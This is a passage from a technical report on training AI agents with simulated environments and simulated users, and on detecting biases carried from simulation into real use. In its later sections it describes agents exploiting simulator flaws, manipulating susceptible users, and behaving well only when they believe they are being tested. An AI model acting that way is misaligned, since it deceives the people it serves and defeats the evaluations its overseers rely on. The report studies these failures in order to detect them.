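Here f is the model's average prediction, ŝ and â are the recorded state and action, and s and a are the new ones. Suppose a motor command moved a robot 1.0 meter, while the model predicts 1.3 meters for that command and 1.5 meters for a slightly stronger one. The corrected prediction for the stronger command is 1.0 + 1.5 − 1.3 = 1.2 meters. If the policy repeats the recorded action, the model's two predictions cancel and the simulation reproduces the recorded outcome, however inaccurate the model is.

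Fröhlich and colleagues compared this with a modified version of MBPO. The two performed about equally on four tasks in one physics program. On another program's versions of the same tasks, which had more varied starting positions, the corrected method learned good policies while the uncorrected one learned little or nothing. They also found that single-step rollouts didn't provide enough variety on a running task, contrary to Janner and colleagues' finding that one step is often enough.

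The correction works only while the policy stays close to the recorded behavior, and it assumes the agent can see the whole state. It also relies on subtraction, which has no obvious meaning for order records or customer messages. Zhang and colleagues' simulator does something similar when it replays a recorded tool response. This is exact for calls that appear in the record but doesn't help with new calls, where an agent is most likely to find a flaw. A developer could give the simulator the nearest recorded response and prompt it to change only what the new call would change, but the simulator might still change the wrong thing.

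### Repairing a world model with preferences

Real outcomes aren't always available, but people can often tell that a simulated one is impossible. RENEW, the method of Bhamidipaty and colleagues, uses such judgements to retrain the world model itself. A reviewer sees two simulated transitions and chooses the more realistic one. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-probabilities that the world model gives to the two transitions, the training treats the chance of the first being preferred as

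1/(1 + exp(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)),

and adjusts the model so that realistic transitions become more likely.

A reviewer's judgment of a simulation can depend on the question asked. In one example, two simulated routes lead through a maze, one in seven steps and the other in three because it passes through a wall. A reviewer asked which route is more realistic would reject the shorter one, but a reviewer asked which is better might choose it and reinforce the error.

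RENEW chooses transitions by training several copies of the model and concentrating on situations where their predictions disagree. The table shows how often models of simple mazes predicted the right result before and after training on 1,600 preferences.

| Maze size | Before repair | Randomly chosen situations | Situations chosen by RENEW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
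| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

Preferences are better suited to repairing a model than to creating one. At ten seconds per judgement, a reviewer would need about four and a half hours to give 1,600 preferences. To build a model from scratch this way, Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million preferences to reach the accuracy that 1,000 recorded transitions provided. Giving that many would take about 2,800 hours at the same speed.

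In these experiments, a program that knew the right answers took the place of human reviewers. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also measured the accuracy and uncertainty of the repaired models but didn't test whether agents trained in them stopped exploiting errors. In the shop, a person could easily reject a database that returns an order for a nonsense number, but couldn't tell a genuine delivery date from a plausible invented one. Like a disagreement penalty, RENEW tends to miss errors that every copy of the simulator makes.

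### Code for facts and language models for talk

LOGIGEN, Zeng and colleagues' system, avoids such errors by keeping the database outside the simulator. A language model expands a short description of a business into a rule document, database tables and *triggers*, which are pieces of code that run whenever something tries to change the database. In a business-travel example, flights costing over $1,000 need a manager's approval before anyone issues a ticket. A trigger can block a ticket that breaks this rule and return an error that names the rule. A shop built this way would always reject an invented order number, however the agent phrased its request.

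Another language model checks each part against the rules, and the system accepts code only if it runs. The system then fills the database with cases close to a limit. If a rule allows N bookings, for example, the customer might already have N − 1. Two more models, one playing a client and the other a consultant, explore the possibilities and make real changes to the database. The final contents of the database become the task's answer key, which therefore comes from executed actions rather than a model's prediction. Zeng and colleagues built over 2,000 environments and about 20,000 tasks this way.

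Because the database is exact, Zeng and colleagues can also identify which step of an attempt did harm. GRPO normally gives every step of a successful attempt the same advantage, including mistakes the agent later corrected. They subtract the lost progress, or the penalty for breaking a rule, from the advantage of the step responsible. This helped their 8-billion-parameter agent more than their 32-billion-parameter one.

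The table shows success rates on τ²-Bench, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer throughout.

| Training | 8-billion-parameter agent | 32-billion-parameter agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.8% | 40.7% |
| Imitation of about 3,000 transcripts | 53.5% | 62.7% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 71.8% | 79.5% |
| Imitation of 20,000 transcripts, no reinforcement learning | 72.1% | 77.5% |

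Training the agent to imitate the full set of transcripts worked almost as well as reinforcement learning, so much of the gain may come from copying a good teacher, a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that scores 80.4% on the same test. Zeng and colleagues kept only transcripts in which the database ended in the target state. This filter removes transcripts with failed refunds, but the agent can still copy the teacher's manner and any hidden traits.

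EnvScaler also stores its environments as programs. According to Li and colleagues, one language model tests each program with unusual inputs while another inspects the resulting changes. EnvScaler produced 191 environments that passed these checks, and agents improved as they trained in more environments. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, EnvScaler's 8-billion-parameter agent completed 53.6% of retail tasks and 36.0% of airline tasks, against 79.5% and 54.7% for LOGIGEN's. But GPT-4.1 played the customer for EnvScaler's agent and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so for LOGIGEN's, so the environments may not explain the whole difference.

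Executable software prevents invented tool results and forgotten changes, and it provides a score that an agent can't raise directly through flattery. Its main drawback is that someone has to specify each environment precisely, although EnvSimBench's small specialist simulator cut the cost of building such environments by over 90%. Li and colleagues note that the methods for checking the software are specific to each domain and that there is no general standard for a correct environment.

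The software can also be wrong. If the model that writes the triggers omits a 30-day limit on refunds, the exploring models can issue a late refund, which then becomes part of the answer key. An agent might also rely on the database to block forbidden actions, which could cause violations in real shops that write their rules in a document and trust the agent to follow them. LOGIGEN's penalty for breaking rules discourages this reliance. The customer is still a language model, which is how Zeng and colleagues' agent could overfit to DeepSeek-V3.2 despite an exact database.

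### Simulated users fitted to people

The conversation can't be turned into code, but a simulated user can learn from messages real people wrote. For MIMESIS, Phan and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to predict people's next messages in conversations with assistants. They then added a dataset in which people explained why they had sent a message and how they felt about the reply, and taught the simulator to write a similar private thought before each message.

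Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the simulator to show 13 awkward habits found in those conversations, including hiding what a good answer would look like, gradually changing the request, and refusing to answer clarifying questions. The reward depended on whether the habit appeared at a sensible point, sounded natural and fitted the customer's circumstances.

On τ-bench, a GPT-5.5 agent's success rate with models trained to simulate users was within 10.3 percentage points of its rate with people. With off-the-shelf models, the difference was always at least 14.9 points. In a separate comparison with records of human behavior, the 9-billion-parameter MIMESIS scored 94.0 out of 100, and the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5, scored 80.6. MIMESIS was furthest ahead in how it paced the conversation and released information.

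The agent that Phan and colleagues trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 across the nine unfamiliar simulated users, compared with 26.1 for the one trained with GPT-5.5. Its lead ranged from 1.5 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Three of the eight test environments were also new to both agents.

A further step raised the average to 31.1. After each conversation, a coaching model read the simulated user's private thoughts and next message and wrote a note on how the agent could have replied better. Training then gave more weight to words in the agent's reply that seemed more likely given the note. This uses more of the simulator's output, but it also lets the simulator's errors about people affect the agent more directly.

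*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (May 2026) applies a similar idea to document editing and math tutoring. Its calibrated simulator is Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on users' recorded messages and given the correct answer so that it can object when the agent is wrong. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter agent. The editing score measures how closely the final text matches a target.

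| Training | Document editing | Math accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Recorded conversations only | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Live conversations with a prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Live conversations with the calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the prompted simulator made the agent worse at editing than it had been with no training, and calibration reversed this. The extra gain in math is less certain, because results for the prompted simulator had a standard deviation of 3.4 points over three runs. More importantly, the recorded users' messages came from a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, rather than from people. The experiment shows that a small simulator can learn better habits from a large one, but it doesn't show that the small simulator became more human.

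The same paper derives a limit on the sim-to-real gap that applies to any simulated user. If δ_i is the simulator's average error at turn i, measured as the sum of the differences in probability over all possible replies, then

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max · Σ (H − i) · δ_i.

If R_max is 1 and the error is the same at every turn, the limit is 55δ for a 10-turn conversation and 210δ for a 20-turn one. The average is over conversations the trained agent would have with real people, so a simulator that closely matches people's conversations with an older assistant might still be inaccurate for a new agent that behaves differently.

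Li and colleagues describe a method called BehR that focuses on errors that affect what an agent does. A predicted web page can be almost identical to the real one and still omit the one product the agent was looking for. BehR therefore rewards a simulator when a fixed reference agent would be about as likely to take the recorded next action after the predicted page as after the real one. This ignores harmless differences in wording, but an agent in training may start to depend on details that don't affect the reference agent.

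Few of these gains have been tested with people. The "real" environments in the experiments with MBPO and on-policy correction were physics simulations, and language models played the users in the tests of LOGIGEN and in the comparison of agents trained with MIMESIS. The exception is Suh and colleagues' study, in which people preferred the writing assistant whose simulated user had learned from human messages, but those assistants used no tools.

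### Comparing simulated and real reward during training

An agent can still absorb a bias despite these remedies, so the developer also needs ways to detect it. The most direct is to save the agent at regular intervals during training and score each version both in simulation and in reality. If the simulated score keeps rising while the real one falls, the agent has probably begun to exploit the simulator or adapt too closely to it. A single comparison at the end of training would not show when this began or which version is best to keep.

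Real scores are expensive, and small samples make them imprecise. With 400 real conversations per version, the standard error of a success rate is up to 2.5 percentage points, so a difference of less than about 7 points between two versions could be due to chance. The developer could reduce this noise by pooling several versions or using the same tasks for each, but a slow decline would still take time to detect.

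Overall scores also hide bad behavior in rare situations. The agent that learned to trust anyone claiming to be a store manager would score well in reality too if no impostors appeared in the sample. Scoring each kind of request separately would help if the developer thought to separate the right ones. Real-world scores also miss some failures. A database check doesn't record that the agent was rude, and customers surveyed at the end of the chat would give high marks for a promised refund that never arrives. Asking them again a week later would reveal the missing refund.

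### Changing the simulator at test time

Testing with a different simulator costs much less. The decline in Zeng and colleagues' retail agent appeared when GPT-4.1 played the customer, but not with DeepSeek-V3.2, which had played the customer in training. The test is more informative if the new simulator comes from another company, was trained on human messages, or behaves in ways the training customers never did. For example, to find out whether an agent has learned to ask for an order number, a developer could use a simulated customer who never volunteers one.

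Published results often make this comparison difficult. In Zeng and colleagues' table of τ²-Bench scores, the simulated customer is played by DeepSeek-V3.2 for some agents and by GPT-4.1, GPT-4o or Gemini 3 Pro for others, and many entries list no model for the customer. Seshadri and colleagues found that changing only the model that plays the customer can move an agent's score by nearly 9 points.

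If the score drops, the agent may have exploited the old simulator, or it may be unused to how the new one gives information. Reading its conversations with both simulators on the same task should help to distinguish these explanations. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence than a drop, because the simulators may share the bias. For example, Suh and colleagues' simple-prompt assistant improved with every simulated user, but people didn't clearly prefer it.

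### Training matched pairs of agents

To test whether a trait of the simulator causes a habit in the agent, a developer can train two otherwise identical agents in simulators that differ only in that trait. In the shop, one agent's simulated customer might always give the order number in the first message, while the other's gives it only when asked. Both agents are then tested on the same mixed group of customers. If the first agent asks for the number less often, the simulated customer's habit is the likely cause. The tests of hidden preferences in referees used the same method, comparing matched agents whose referees preferred different animals.

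One pair of training runs is rarely enough, because runs with identical settings can turn out differently. If success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, detecting a true difference of 3 points with 80% probability would take about 16 pairs, or 32 runs. Tang and colleagues needed 30 hours for one run on an eight-GPU machine, so 32 runs would take 960 hours of machine time. Larger effects need fewer pairs, and measuring the habit itself is usually more sensitive than measuring overall success.

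Zeng and colleagues' temperature experiment was a test of this kind, with one pair. Changing the temperature affected many aspects of the customer's behavior, so the result doesn't show which of them the agent had relied on. Prompts have the same problem. Telling GPT-5-mini to act more like a real customer made it both blunter and more uncertain. The method also can't detect a bias that both versions of the simulator share, or one that nobody has thought to vary.

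### People, and agents that recognize a simulation

A trial with people is the only one of these tests that doesn't depend on another simulator's realism, but it needs many conversations to find rare faults. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of conversations, testers need 299 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. Paid participants who follow a script also differ from customers with their own money at stake. They probably won't pretend to be store managers unless someone asks them to, and they have less reason to complain when a refund fails to arrive. A real shop could start with a few real customers and have staff approve each refund, but the agent would then work under different conditions from those of its later job.

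All the tests that use simulators have a further weakness, because an agent that can tell a simulated customer from a real one might behave differently with each. One clue is message length. People in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* wrote far more messages of three words or fewer than GPT-4o did. At those rates, if messages were independent, GPT-4o would be about 28 times as likely as a person to write ten messages in a row without a short one. An agent could also notice order records that are too tidy, or a customer who never makes a typo.

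An agent that trains only with simulated customers gets no extra reward for using the clues to recognize them, because it never meets anyone else. If real conversations are mixed in and a trick works only on simulated customers, the most rewarding policy is to use it on them and behave properly with people, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbots singled out susceptible users. Such an agent might do little harm in a real shop, but its scores in simulation would no longer mean much.

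An agent that behaves well because it thinks it is being tested is more worrying. Such beliefs can matter a lot, as the late version of o3 broke its promise far less often when it had learned that its grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues gave the model this belief through fine-tuning, so their 2026 experiment doesn't show that an agent would work out for itself that a customer is simulated.

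An agent that recognized that it was in a simulation could undermine each of the simulated tests. Switching to another language model doesn't help if the agent recognizes both as simulations, and two matched agents may both hide the same habit. More realistic simulated users, such as MIMESIS, should leave fewer clues. A developer could also start some tests from recorded conversations with real customers and check whether the agent behaves differently in similar conversations that are wholly simulated. A difference would be a warning, although it could also arise because the real and simulated customers write differently. If the agent behaves the same in both, it may still have recognized the recorded conversations as tests, for instance because the dates are old or the orders are no longer in the system. Checking the agent's ordinary work with customers avoids most of these clues, but it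 can reveal a harmful habit only after the agent has used it on someone.
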